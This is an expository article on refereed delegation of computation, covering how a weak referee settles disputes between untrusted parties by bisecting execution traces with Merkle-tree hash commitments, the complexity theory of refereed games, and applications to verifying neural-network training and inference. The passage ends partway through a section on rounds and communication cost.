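# Refereed delegation and bisection: how to find the step where two computations diverge

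## What the parties disagree about and what a referee can check

Refereed delegation is a way for a client to get a correct answer from computers it has no reason to trust. The client gives a program it can't run itself to two or more parties, and each party runs it and reports a result. If the results agree, the client accepts the answer. If they differ, a referee questions the parties until the disagreement is narrowed to one small step, then runs that step. The referee, who may be the client, can do far less computation than the parties. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum named the method in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011). Their journal paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), described a prototype for Windows programs that they tested on live cloud servers. Blockchain developers later used the idea to settle disputes over transactions, and several groups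 have since applied it to neural networks.

Large neural networks fit the setting because few people can run one themselves. A customer sends a prompt or a training job to a hosting company and gets back text or a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user today cannot check that a response came from the model the developer names. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper one. Training offers more ways to cheat. In *Verde*, a refereed-delegation protocol for machine learning, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) mention a lazy party that trains for less time than it claims and a malicious one that plants a backdoor in the model. A faulty memory chip can also spoil a result accidentally.

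### Programs, states and traces

The *state* of a running program is everything that determines what it will do next. For an ordinary processor, the state is the contents of its registers and memory. For neural network training, it is the weights plus any values the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) keeps between updates. A step turns one state into the next, and the *trace* is the full sequence of states from input to output. A program is *deterministic* if each state completely determines the next, so that the same input always gives the same trace. Programs that use random numbers can also be deterministic if all parties start their random-number generators from the same seed.

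A program starts from 3 and, four times, doubles its number and adds one. The correct trace is 3, 7, 15, 31, 63. One party reports 63 and another reports 61, and the second party's trace is 3, 7, 15, 30, 61. Both traces start at 3 but end differently, so there must be a step where the parties start with the same number and get different results. In this example, that step starts from 15. The referee doubles 15, adds one, gets 31, and knows that the second party is wrong. The referee has computed only one of the four steps and can ignore the last one, which the second party computed correctly from its wrong number.

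The same argument holds for a program with a billion steps, where the referee saves more work by running one step instead of all of them. The referee finds that step by bisection, which repeatedly splits the disputed stretch of the trace and keeps a part where the parties agree on the start but dispute the end. The test of the one remaining step is called the *leaf check*.

A leaf check shows that one party broke the rules at one step, but not that the other party got everything right. Suppose the first party's trace had been 3, 7, 15, 31, 64. The referee would still catch the second party at the step from 15, and would then accept 64 without ever checking the first party's bad last step.

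### One honest party is enough, and none is not

Showing that one party is wrong establishes that the other's answer is right only if at least one party is honest, meaning that it ran the program as specified and answers the referee truthfully. Refereed delegation makes this assumption. An honest party cannot lose a dispute, because the referee will reproduce its version of whichever step the search ends on. Arun and colleagues state the guarantee for any number *k* of parties with different outputs (parties that report the same output count as one). If one of them is honest, the referee accepts its output and catches the other *k* − 1.

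A majority vote needs most parties to be honest, whereas refereed delegation needs only one. If three parties out of five agree on the same false result, a vote accepts it. Under refereed delegation, the referee compares that result with the honest parties' claim, and the false one fails at the leaf check. The same would happen with ninety-nine liars and one honest party. This matters most in open networks, where one adversary can pose as many parties (a Sybil attack) and outvote everyone else.

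The guarantee no longer holds when no party is honest. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the referee then still catches *k* − 1 parties, but accepts the last one's wrong output and finds no evidence against it. It is worse if all the parties report the *same* wrong output, because then there is no dispute and the referee never checks anything. This can happen without collusion. Two parties that rent machines in the same data center can suffer the same fault, as Arun and colleagues point out, and two parties with the same bug in their software will make the same error. A second party therefore adds little protection unless it can fail independently of the first.

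In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) apply the two-party setting to choosing the better of two machine-learning models. They note that one can assume the parties are rivals in a game that only one can win, instead of assuming that either is honest. Their definitions still require an honest party. For two self-interested rivals, they offer supporting evidence but no general theorem. Part of that evidence is that refereed delegation already works in commercial systems that pay people to tell the truth.

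### Hashes and Merkle trees

A referee too weak to run the program usually can't store its states either. The saved state of a large model in training, for example, can take up many gigabytes. The parties therefore send hashes of their states. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes and is *collision-resistant*, which means that nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash. Sending the hash of a state is therefore a *commitment* to that state, because the party cannot later produce a different one that matches. The referee can also tell whether two parties hold the same state by comparing their 32-byte hashes.

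With a single hash of the whole state, though, the referee can check one value inside the state only by receiving all of it. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, solves this. For four items A, B, C and D, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the party computes:

```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA ‖ hB)          hCD = H(hC ‖ hD)
root = H(hAB ‖ hCD)
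```

It sends the referee only the root. Suppose that a dispute later turns on the third item, and the party says it was C. The party sends C together with hD and hAB. The referee then works upward:

1. It hashes C to get hC.
2. It joins hC to hD and hashes the pair to get hCD.
3. It joins hAB to hCD, hashes that pair, and compares the result with the root it already holds.

If the two match, C was the third item. To pass off another value in its place, the party would have to find two different inputs with the same hash along the path to the root, which collision resistance rules out. The two extra hashes, hD and hAB, are the *membership proof*. Its length grows with the height of the tree, so a proof takes 2 hashes for four items, 20 for about a million and 30 (960 bytes) for about a billion.

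The items can be words of memory, blocks of weights or whole states of a trace. In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a dispute protocol for neural networks, the model's owner publishes one root for the weights and another for the network's structure before anybody runs the model. If the parties later disagree about which weights a step should have used, a membership proof settles it without further computation.

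A hash cannot show how far apart two states are. If only the last binary digit of one weight among billions changes, the new hash looks as different from the old one as the hash of an unrelated model would. This is not a problem for programs that work with whole numbers, because any difference is an error.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Neural networks mostly work with *floating-point* numbers, which have a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce the arithmetic of graphics processors (GPUs), describes how addition works. The hardware shifts the number with the smaller exponent until the two exponents match, adds, and shifts the sum back into standard form. It can keep only a limited number of digits, so it rounds, and the smaller number can lose some or all of its digits.

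This makes the order of additions matter. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of a = 10³⁰, b = −10³⁰ and c = 1. Adding a and b first gives 0, and adding c then gives 1. Adding b and c first should give a 30-digit number, but a 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven digits, so the sum rounds to −10³⁰, and adding a then gives 0. So (a + b) + c is 1 and a + (b + c) is 0, even though nobody made an error. This means floating-point addition is not *associative*. In most real cases, the order affects only the last digits.

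A GPU is fast because it does thousands of operations at once, which is also why the order of additions can change. One entry of a matrix product is a sum of perhaps thousands of terms. The GPU splits the sum among groups of threads, and the hardware then combines their partial sums. In the implementation that *Reproducible LoRA Inference* examines, each group adds its partial sum to a common total as soon as it finishes, so two runs on the same chip can differ. More typically, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device repeats its own results exactly, and differences appear between types of device. Libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS choose among many matrix-multiplication routines according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. Each routine divides up the sum in its own way, and two kinds of chip may use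 different routines. Nvidia's matrix units also handle intermediate sums differently from one generation to the next.

Some of these differences disappear when the program converts its numbers to a lower precision. Others carry through to the scores a language model uses to pick its next token (a word or piece of a word). The model usually picks the same token anyway. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that when it picks a different one, all the text after it can change.

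Two honest parties with different GPUs can report different hashes because they add the same numbers in different orders. If the referee compares hashes, the search will lead to some large sum, and the referee will rule against whichever honest party added in a different order from the referee's own. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues force every party to add in the same order, while Yao and colleagues let results differ up to a set tolerance.

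### What the alternatives cost

The simplest alternative is for the referee to rerun the whole program, but as Arun and colleagues observe, a client with access to a trusted referee of that capacity could have asked it for the answer in the first place. Trusted hardware, meaning a processor that runs code in a sealed-off area and signs a statement of what it ran, spares the client a second run. But the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Yao and colleagues add that such hardware can leak secrets and slows large models down. A cryptographic proof of execution avoids both the rerun and the need to trust a chip. The party attaches a string of data that anyone can check and that it could not feasibly have produced for a wrong result. The objection has always been the overhead. In early 2025 Arun and colleagues, relying on systems from 2024, put it at no less than 10,000 times the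 original program. That figure is now out of date for inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it). Solberg's system Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a model's output as to compute it. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, has an overhead of about 72 times relative to ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Refereed delegation has an overhead of at least two times the original program, since two parties run it, and less than ten times by Arun and colleagues' estimate. Its overhead is therefore still lower, by a factor of somewhere between four and fifty.

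The table compares the two new systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a much smaller model.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.36 s | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, one GPU | 134.8 MiB | 19 s, one processor core | Solberg |
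| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) | about 110 tokens per second, one GPU | 18.78 MB | about 17 s, 24 threads | Pogorelec |

The rows are not fully comparable. According to Solberg, a Sable proof covers every token of a reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. FlashProve also keeps the weights secret, unlike Sable.

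Training is a much longer computation to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for training, takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove a sample of 512 tokens on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and a training run processes vastly more text than that.

The rounding problem also affects proofs. A proof is about one exactly defined function, and floating-point inference is not one, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. The proof covers the whole-number version, which the provider has to serve in place of the original.

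With a cryptographic proof, the client needs no second party. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights, whereas refereed delegation needs an honest party that has the weights and is willing to run the model again. The advantage of refereed delegation is that the parties do very little extra work as long as nobody disagrees. In the comparison that timed zkLLM at 388.3 seconds, committing to an entire trace with a Merkle tree took 5.8 milliseconds.

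## Refereed games in complexity theory

Refereed delegation grew out of complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) asked how much a weak judge can learn from two all-powerful advisers when one of them is lying. They compared this to a trial in which both lawyers know the case in detail and the judge has little time. One lawyer's client wins if the judge gets the facts right, and the other's wins if the judge gets them wrong, but the judge doesn't know which lawyer is which.

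### The model and what it can settle

In a *refereed game*, two parties called provers argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain program outputs 1 on a certain input. The provers, known as the yes-prover and the no-prover, have unlimited computing power. The referee may toss coins but must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It communicates with each prover privately. In one round, it sends each prover a message and gets a reply.

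Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, define what it means for a refereed game to work with error ε. The prover arguing for the true answer, whether yes or no, must have a strategy that convinces the referee with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the other prover does.

Theorists measure the power of a model of computation by the class of problems it can solve. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE allows unlimited time but only a polynomial amount of memory. EXP allows time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length. Each class contains the one before it, and EXP is provably larger than P.

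| Who advises the referee | Rounds | Problems the referee can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One untrusted prover | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, all messages public | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, private messages | One | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, private messages | Polynomially many | EXP |

Feige and Kilian proved the one-round result in 1997. They also proved that refereed games with polynomially many rounds can decide every language in EXP. Koller and Megiddo had already shown that such games cannot decide any language outside EXP.

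With two competing provers, a referee can settle in one round the same problems that a single prover can settle over many rounds. A single prover could not cover PSPACE in one round unless several classes that theorists believe to be different were the same, as Gutoski (2010) points out in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*. With two competing provers and many rounds, the referee can learn the outcome of computations exponentially longer than any it could run. Gutoski listed the cases in between, where the number of rounds is fixed but greater than one, as an open problem.

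### Settling a question by playing a game

The first protocol, by Feige and colleagues, uses a two-player game that always ends after polynomially many moves. One such game is generalized geography. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes it as an abstract version of a car game in which players take turns naming countries, each name starting with the last letter of the previous one. In the abstract version, the players push a marker along the arrows of a diagram. They can use each arrow only once, and the first player who cannot move loses.

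From any starting position, one side can always win with perfect play, but working out which side is hard. The problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. The referee asks both provers which side wins. If they disagree, the referee has each play the side it named. The honest prover named the winning side and plays perfectly, so it wins. The referee only has to track the marker and check that moves are legal.

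The protocol also works for more than two provers, as long as one is honest. The referee picks two that gave different answers, lets them play, discards the loser and repeats until the remaining provers agree.

### Why private messages matter

In the geography protocol, each prover can see everything the other does, and the protocol can still decide every problem in PSPACE. No game in which the provers see every message and coin toss can decide a problem outside PSPACE, because such a game has perfect information, like chess. A computer can work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible exchanges one branch at a time. It only has to remember the current branch, which has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough.

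Feige and colleagues proved that secret coins alone do not get the referee past PSPACE if the cheater sees the honest prover's message in each round before sending its own. If the referee instead knew that the honest prover always spoke second, it could settle any yes-or-no question. The honest prover would look at the cheater's bit and choose its own so that the two bits differ exactly when the answer is yes.

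*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys several other changes to public games that do not affect their power, including replacing one of the two players with coin tosses. In the most surprising one, due to Condon and colleagues, the provers write out a public debate in a suitable code, and the referee reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is. The referee can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

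The tree search no longer works when messages are private. A prover cannot react to messages it hasn't seen, so it must act the same way at all points in the tree that look alike to it. Its best strategy may be to randomize among moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an algorithm can't find such a strategy one branch at a time. The known algorithms process the whole tree, which is exponentially large, and this gives the upper bound of EXP.

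Privacy lets the referee cross-examine the provers by asking one for a large set of values and the other for a single value from the same set. The first prover doesn't know which value the referee will compare, so it has to get nearly all of them right.

### Following a disagreement through a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a computation drawn as a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one. The following circuit has four input bits and six gates in three layers:

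```
a = x1 AND x2     b = x3 OR x4     c = x2 OR x4
d = a OR b        e = b AND c
out = d AND e
```

Take the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0. The correct values are a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, e = 0 and out = 0. An honest prover reports 0 and a dishonest one reports 1. The referee can find the liar without evaluating the whole circuit:

1. It asks both provers for d and e. The honest prover answers 1 and 0. The liar has claimed that d AND e is 1, so it must answer 1 and 1, since any other answer would contradict its own claim. The provers now disagree about e.
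2. It asks for b and c, the inputs of e. The honest prover answers 1 and 0, and the liar again has to answer 1 and 1. They disagree about c.
3. Gate c is x2 OR x4. The liar must now claim that one of these two bits is 1. The referee reads the input, sees that both are 0, and rejects the liar's answer.

Two provers who disagree about a gate's output must disagree about one of its inputs, unless one of them contradicts itself. The disagreement therefore moves down one layer at a time until it reaches a bit that the referee can read. The referee asks about only two gates per layer.

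The number of layers is the circuit's *depth*, and the walk takes one round per layer. This is fine for a computation that does most of its work in parallel. But if each step of a program depends on the previous one, the circuit is about as deep as the program is long, so a billion steps would take roughly a billion rounds. The referee can't save rounds by asking all its questions at once, because it doesn't know in advance which gates the disagreement will pass through and would have to ask for the value of every gate.

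Halving the trace instead of stepping through it helps if each state is short enough to send. A trace of 2ⁿ steps needs only *n* halvings, so two provers can settle any PSPACE problem this way. But a computation in EXP can have exponentially long states. Sending a hash instead would not help, because a prover with unlimited computing power can find two states with the same hash.

### What algebra adds

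The referee needs a short fingerprint of a long list of values, one that even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot fake, and polynomials provide it. For the layer of the circuit that holds d and e, the polynomial is the straight line with value d at point 0 and e at point 1. The honest prover's values, 1 and 0, give the line 1 − *t*, while the liar's values, 1 and 1, give the constant 1. These lines agree only at *t* = 0, so if the arithmetic is modulo 101, they differ at 100 of the 101 possible points. A referee who checks a random point therefore has a 99% chance of noticing that the provers disagree, even though they disagree about only one gate.

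For a larger layer, the polynomial has several variables and a small degree in each. This polynomial, called the layer's *low-degree extension*, is the only one of that degree that matches the gate values at the points assigned to gates. Two different polynomials of total degree *D* agree at a random point with probability at most *D* divided by the number of values each coordinate can take. The referee makes this probability small by computing modulo a large enough prime.

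Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, use these polynomials to get from one layer to the next. Gates become arithmetic: u AND v is *uv*, and u OR v is *u* + *v* − *uv*. Write V₀ for the polynomial of the output layer, V₁ for the layer below it, and so on down to the input. Then for any point *z*,

```
V_i(z) = sum over all gates p, q in layer i+1 of
         B_i(z, p, q) · V_(i+1)(p) · V_(i+1)(q)
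```

where B_i depends only on the wiring. The sum has far too many terms for the referee to add up. A technique called *sum-check* reduces it to one term. The prover sends a short polynomial *g*(*t*) in one variable, which gives the value of the sum when the first coordinate is fixed at *t* and all the others still range over the gates. The referee checks that the values of *g* add up to the total that the prover claimed, picks a random number *r*, and asks the prover to justify *g*(*r*) in the same way for the next coordinate. If the claimed total was false, then *g* is false as well, and a false *g* is also wrong at nearly every *r*. When all the coordinates are fixed, the referee needs the value of V_(i+1) at only two points. It has moved down one layer, and at the bottom it can evaluate the input's polynomial itself.

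Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built a protocol for a single prover on this idea in 2008. It takes about *d* · polylog(*s*) rounds for a circuit with *s* gates and depth *d*, where polylog(*s*) is a fixed power of log *s*. It needs this many rounds because the prover must send each polynomial before learning the random point where it will be checked. Otherwise, the prover could send a false polynomial that matches the correct one at that point.

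Kol and Raz use the second prover to avoid the wait. Their referee sends one prover a set of curves and the other a set of points and lines that meet those curves. Neither prover can tell where they meet, so the referee can send all its questions at once. Each prover replies with the circuit's polynomials restricted to its own curves or lines. The referee then checks these polynomials, working upward from the input. Each correct polynomial from one prover gives the referee the true value of the other prover's next polynomial at a secret point. A false polynomial will almost certainly disagree with that value, and since one prover is honest, the first disagreement shows which prover lied.

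### Trading rounds for communication

This one-round protocol exchanges *d* · polylog(*s*) bits. Kol and Raz show that *r* rounds reduce this to *d*^(1/*r*) · polylog(*s*) bits. For a circuit of depth one million, the first factor is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three. With about log *d* / log log *s* rounds, the first factor falls to about log *s*, so the total is polylog(*s*) bits. The probability of error is at most about 1/log *s*, and the referee can reduce it by repeating the protocol.

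The referee also must know the wiring of the circuit, and reading a list of *s* gates would take as long as running the computation. The efficient version therefore works only for *log-space uniform* circuits, which are regular enough for a program to generate using only about log *s* bits of memory. For these, the referee's running time is also *d*^(1/*r*) · polylog(*s*), plus the time to evaluate the input's polynomial at one point, which is nearly proportional to the length of the input.

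In their 2011 paper on refereed delegation, Canetti and colleagues independently found a similar one-round protocol. It works for log-space uniform circuits in NC, the class of circuits whose size is polynomial in *n* and whose depth is at most a power of log *n*. A parallel machine can evaluate these circuits very quickly, and their small depth keeps the messages short. The protocol is *statistically sound*, meaning that even a cheater with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of success. All the one-round protocols for a single server known at the time were sound only if the cheater could not break some piece of cryptography.

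The trade-off could also help prove circuit lower bounds. A shallow circuit for a function implies a short protocol, so a proof that no short protocol exists would rule out the circuit. Kol and Raz consider a setting in which two players each hold half of the input and question the same pair of rival provers. They point out that a function lies outside NC if every one-round protocol for it in this setting exchanges more than polylog(*n*) bits.

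### When the honest prover is a real computer

The early results have little bearing on delegation in practice because the honest prover also needs unlimited computing power. In the geography protocol, it has to play perfectly, and no computer can do that on a large diagram. A cloud provider can run a customer's program, but it can't solve arbitrary problems in PSPACE. The referee is too strong as well, because most programs people want to delegate finish in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time referee could run them itself.

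Delegation therefore has to reduce the work on both sides. The honest prover should do little more than run the program, and the referee should do much less than that. The protocol of Kol and Raz partly achieves this, since its honest provers run in time polynomial in *s*, but that bound is loose. If the polynomial were *s*², the honest prover would need 10¹⁸ operations for a circuit with a billion gates. Depth is also a problem, because a long sequential program needs either very large messages or several rounds.

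If the honest prover is an ordinary computer, we can naturally assume that the cheater is one too, and under that assumption hash commitments are secure. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's multi-round protocol relies on these commitments and works for ordinary sequential programs without any of the algebra.

### Choosing the better of two models

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, revised March 2026) describes how a referee, called the learner, can use competing provers to choose the more accurate of two models. If the models predict how proteins interact, for example, testing a single prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them, so the aim is to test as few predictions as possible.

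Let *f* be the true function and *h*₀ and *h*₁ the two models. The loss L(*h*) is a model's average error, for example the fraction of inputs on which it is wrong. With high probability, the learner must choose a model *h* that satisfies

```
L(h) ≤ α · min(L(h0), L(h1)) + η
```

An additive guarantee, with α = 1, is the easier kind. A learner without provers would draw about 1/η² random inputs and find the true answer for each. With two provers, it sends them the inputs, and they report the values of *f* and of both models. If they disagree, the learner checks one disputed value itself and accepts the other values from the prover that was right. It never needs more than one experiment, for the same reason that a leaf check needs only one step.

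An additive guarantee can't separate two very good models. If one is wrong on one input in a billion and the other on two in a billion, a tolerance of η = 0.001 treats them as equal. Canetti and colleagues therefore concentrate on the case η = 0 and α = 1 + ε, where the chosen model's loss must be within a small factor of the better one's. The models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers, and a random sample of about 1 + 1/ε² of those inputs is enough to compare them. But such inputs may be so rare that the learner would almost never find one by chance, and it can't trust a prover to choose them at random. The solution is a protocol that lets the learner draw correctly distributed samples with the provers' help, even from a vanishingly small set. The protocol relies on settling disputes about sums. Two provers who disagree about a total must also disagree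 about the total over at least one half of the range, so the learner can again narrow the dispute to a single item by repeated halving.

When all *n*-bit inputs are equally likely and the loss counts wrong answers, the learner's loss is within a factor of 1 + ε of the better model's. The learner looks up the true function once and exchanges (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(*n*) bits with the provers, where poly(*n*) is some polynomial in *n*. For other distributions, and for losses that measure how far off an answer is, the factor is 3 + ε. With a single prover, the learner would have to look up the true function at almost every input to do as well.

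The learner must be able to choose which input to look up, and it must know more about the distribution of inputs than it can learn from random samples. If either condition fails, the learner needs at least 1/η labeled samples to get an additive error of η, so it cannot reduce the error to zero.

An honest prover that knows nothing about the models beforehand may have to query them on exponentially many inputs to achieve the multiplicative guarantee. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this when the provers can only query the models. Even if everyone can read the models' code, a general polynomial-time protocol would also solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem that researchers believe takes exponential time. The provers can be efficient in special cases where they know something about the models' structure, for instance that each model depends on only a few bits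 of its input.

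## How bisection finds one disputed step

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how to settle a dispute over any program that a computer can finish in reasonable time. The method repeatedly halves the program's trace and compares hashes of the states, using any collision-resistant hash function.

### The protocol

The parties begin from the same initial state, which has to contain everything the program will use, including any files it reads. Number the steps from 1 to *T*, so that step *i* turns state *i* − 1 into state *i*. Each party runs the program, builds a Merkle tree over the words of its final state and sends the referee the root, known as the *state hash*. If the two state hashes match, the referee accepts the result. Otherwise, it runs this search:

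```
lo = 0     (the parties agree on the state hash here)
hi = T     (they disagree here)

while hi - lo > 1:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down
    ask A and B for their state hashes after mid steps
    if the two hashes match:   lo = mid
    otherwise:                 hi = mid

ask A for every memory access in step hi, with membership proofs
run step hi on those values and compute the new state hash
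if it equals A's hash for hi:  A wins
otherwise:                     B wins
```

If the parties agree at the midpoint, the referee keeps the second half of the stretch. If they don't, it keeps the first half.

In Nehab and Teixeira's *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee questions only one party about the last step. If A's version fails, B wins without having its own version tested. This is safe only because one of the two is honest. With more than two parties, the referee tests each party's version of the step and eliminates those whose version fails.

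The parties may also disagree about how many steps the program took. Nehab and Teixeira treat a stopped program as staying in the same state forever, so both traces can run to the same *T*. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, instead have each party report its number of steps. If one party reports 900 steps and the other 1,000, the referee checks that the program has stopped in both final states and that the second party's program was still running after 900 steps. A party that fails either check loses at once.

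### A dispute over 16 steps

Take a program that finds the largest of these 16 numbers:

```
12  31  25  40  18  52  47  9  60  33  88  71  54  20  76  63
```

The program's memory has 18 words. Sixteen hold the numbers, one holds a counter of how many the program has read, and one, called *best*, holds the largest so far. The counter and *best* both start at 0. Each step reads the next number, copies it into *best* if it is larger than the value there, and adds one to the counter.

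Party A runs the program correctly. Party B makes an error at step 11, where it overlooks the 88 and leaves *best* at 60. It follows the program correctly from then on. The value of *best* in the second half of each trace is:

| Steps completed | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 52 | 60 | 60 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Party B | 52 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 76 | 76 |

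The referee sees only hashes. Write h(10, 60) for the state hash when the counter is 10 and *best* is 60. After comparing the final hashes, the referee makes four queries:

| State requested | A's answer | B's answer | Disputed stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 steps | h(16, 88) | h(16, 76) | 0 to 16 |
| After 8 steps | h(8, 52) | h(8, 52) | 8 to 16 |
| After 12 steps | h(12, 88) | h(12, 71) | 8 to 12 |
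| After 10 steps | h(10, 60) | h(10, 60) | 10 to 12 |
| After 11 steps | h(11, 88) | h(11, 60) | 10 to 11 |

Only step 11 remains. The referee asks A for the memory accesses in that step, and A sends five:

1. Read the counter, which is 10. The step must therefore look at number 11.
2. Read number 11, which is 88.
3. Read *best*, which is 60.
4. Write 88 into *best*.
5. Write 11 into the counter.

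A Merkle tree over 18 words, padded with zeros to 32, has five levels above the words, so A sends five hashes with each access. To check a read, the referee hashes the value up to the root and compares the result with h(10, 60), the hash that both parties gave. To carry out a write, the referee first checks the old value in the same way, then replaces it with the new value and hashes up to the root again using the same five hashes. This gives the root of the changed memory without the referee seeing the rest of the memory. The proof for the second write has to match the root that the first write produced.

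The referee ends up with h(11, 88). This is A's hash for the state after 11 steps, so A wins.

The referee runs the step itself to check the list of accesses, known as an *access log*. It works out which address the step must read or write next, and rejects the log if the next entry is for a different address. On a real processor, the instruction is also in memory, so the referee has to check the instruction too.

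### Why the honest party wins

Throughout the search, the parties' hashes match for state *lo* and differ for state *hi*. This is true at the start because the parties share the initial state and dispute the final one. It remains true because each round either moves *lo* to a midpoint where the hashes match or moves *hi* to a midpoint where they differ. Each round also shortens the range between *lo* and *hi*, so the search must end with *hi* = *lo* + 1.

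Because A is honest, its hash for *lo* is the hash of the correct state. B gave the same hash, so B has committed to that state too, whatever its memory contained. The program is deterministic, so only one state can follow, and A's hash for *hi* is the hash of that next state.

The honest party, A, wins whichever party the referee asks for the access log. If the referee asks A, A opens the correct values, and the referee's result matches A's hash for *hi*. If the referee asks B, B has to open values that fit the agreed hash for *lo*. Because the hash is collision-resistant, B can open only the correct values, so the referee gets the same result. B gave a different hash for *hi*, so B loses.

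The proof holds even if B's hashes don't come from an actual run. B can contradict itself or make up a new hash for each query. In the example, B could send the false hash h(8, 53) for the state after 8 steps, which would move the search to the first half. If B then answered truthfully about the states after 4, 6 and 7 steps, the search would end at step 8. There the referee would compare 9 with 52, keep 52 and rule against B.

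B can, however, choose which step the referee checks by sending correct hashes up to that step and false ones after it. B still loses if the referee's check is exact. If the check were unreliable for some kinds of step, B could steer the search to one of them.

B might also refuse to answer. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system in which a party that misses a deadline loses immediately. Nehab and Teixeira use deadlines too. Without them, a liar could block a verdict forever by staying silent. But an honest party also loses if its connection fails or if it can't recompute a state in time, so the guarantee now requires an honest party that responds on time.

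Lying about the memory at the last step doesn't work either. Suppose the referee asks B to justify step 11, and B says that number 11 was 55, in which case leaving *best* at 60 would have been correct. The hashes leading up from 55 do not produce h(10, 60), so the referee rejects the value. If B instead opens number 10, which is 33 and has a valid proof, the referee rejects that too, because the counter shows that the step must read number 11.

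A hash collision would break the protocol. If B knew a false state with the same hash as the correct one, it could switch to the false state and continue correctly from there. When the referee asked B to justify the next step, B could open values from the false state, and they would pass every check. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that for a fixed hash length, even accidental collisions become likely if the task is large enough. Longer hashes solve this. Under Kong and colleagues' definition, an adversary that runs for time *t* finds a collision with probability at most *t*²/2ⁿ, where *n* is a security parameter. With *n* = 256 and *t* = 10²⁴, this bound is about 1 in 10²⁹.

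### When the traces meet again

The search finds a step where agreement turns into disagreement, but there may be several such steps. An error can disappear when the program overwrites the incorrect value, and the two traces are then identical until the next error.

Suppose B overlooks the 88 and also misreads the eighth number as 59 instead of 9. After 8 steps, B's *best* is 59 and A's is 52. The ninth number is 60, so both parties have 60 after step 9, and their states match until step 11. The referee asks for the state after 8 steps, sees different hashes and keeps the first half. The parties agree after 4, 6 and 7 steps, so the search ends at step 8. The referee correctly rules against B, but the error at step 8 had no effect on the result, since B's wrong answer of 76 comes entirely from step 11.

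If B had instead misread the third number as 35, the error would have disappeared at step 4, where the program reads 40. The search would have made the same queries as in the original example and ended at step 11, without revealing B's earlier error at step 3. Which error the search finds depends on where the midpoints fall.

Any of these steps is enough to decide who wins, because the honest party's version is correct at all of them. But which step bisection finds matters to someone who wants to know why the results differ. An engineer who fixed the cause of the error at step 8 and ran B's program again would still get 76. The step may also come after the first error, so it is a poor guide to when a machine began to fail.

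*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) describes the search as finding the first step on which two servers disagree. If the servers compare hashes of states, bisection is certain to find that step only if the traces never match again after they diverge. Otherwise, the referee would have to compare every earlier pair of states to be sure. VerSum's servers instead compare hashes of the program's entire history so far. Once two histories differ, they stay different, so bisection finds the first difference. Nehab and Teixeira also find the earliest disagreement, by having each party commit to its whole trace in advance.

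### Rounds, hashes and recomputation

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a dispute over *T* steps takes about log₂ *T* rounds, or 40 rounds for a trillion steps. Each of the two parties sends one 32-byte hash per round, so over 40 rounds the referee receives 80 hashes, or 2,560 bytes.

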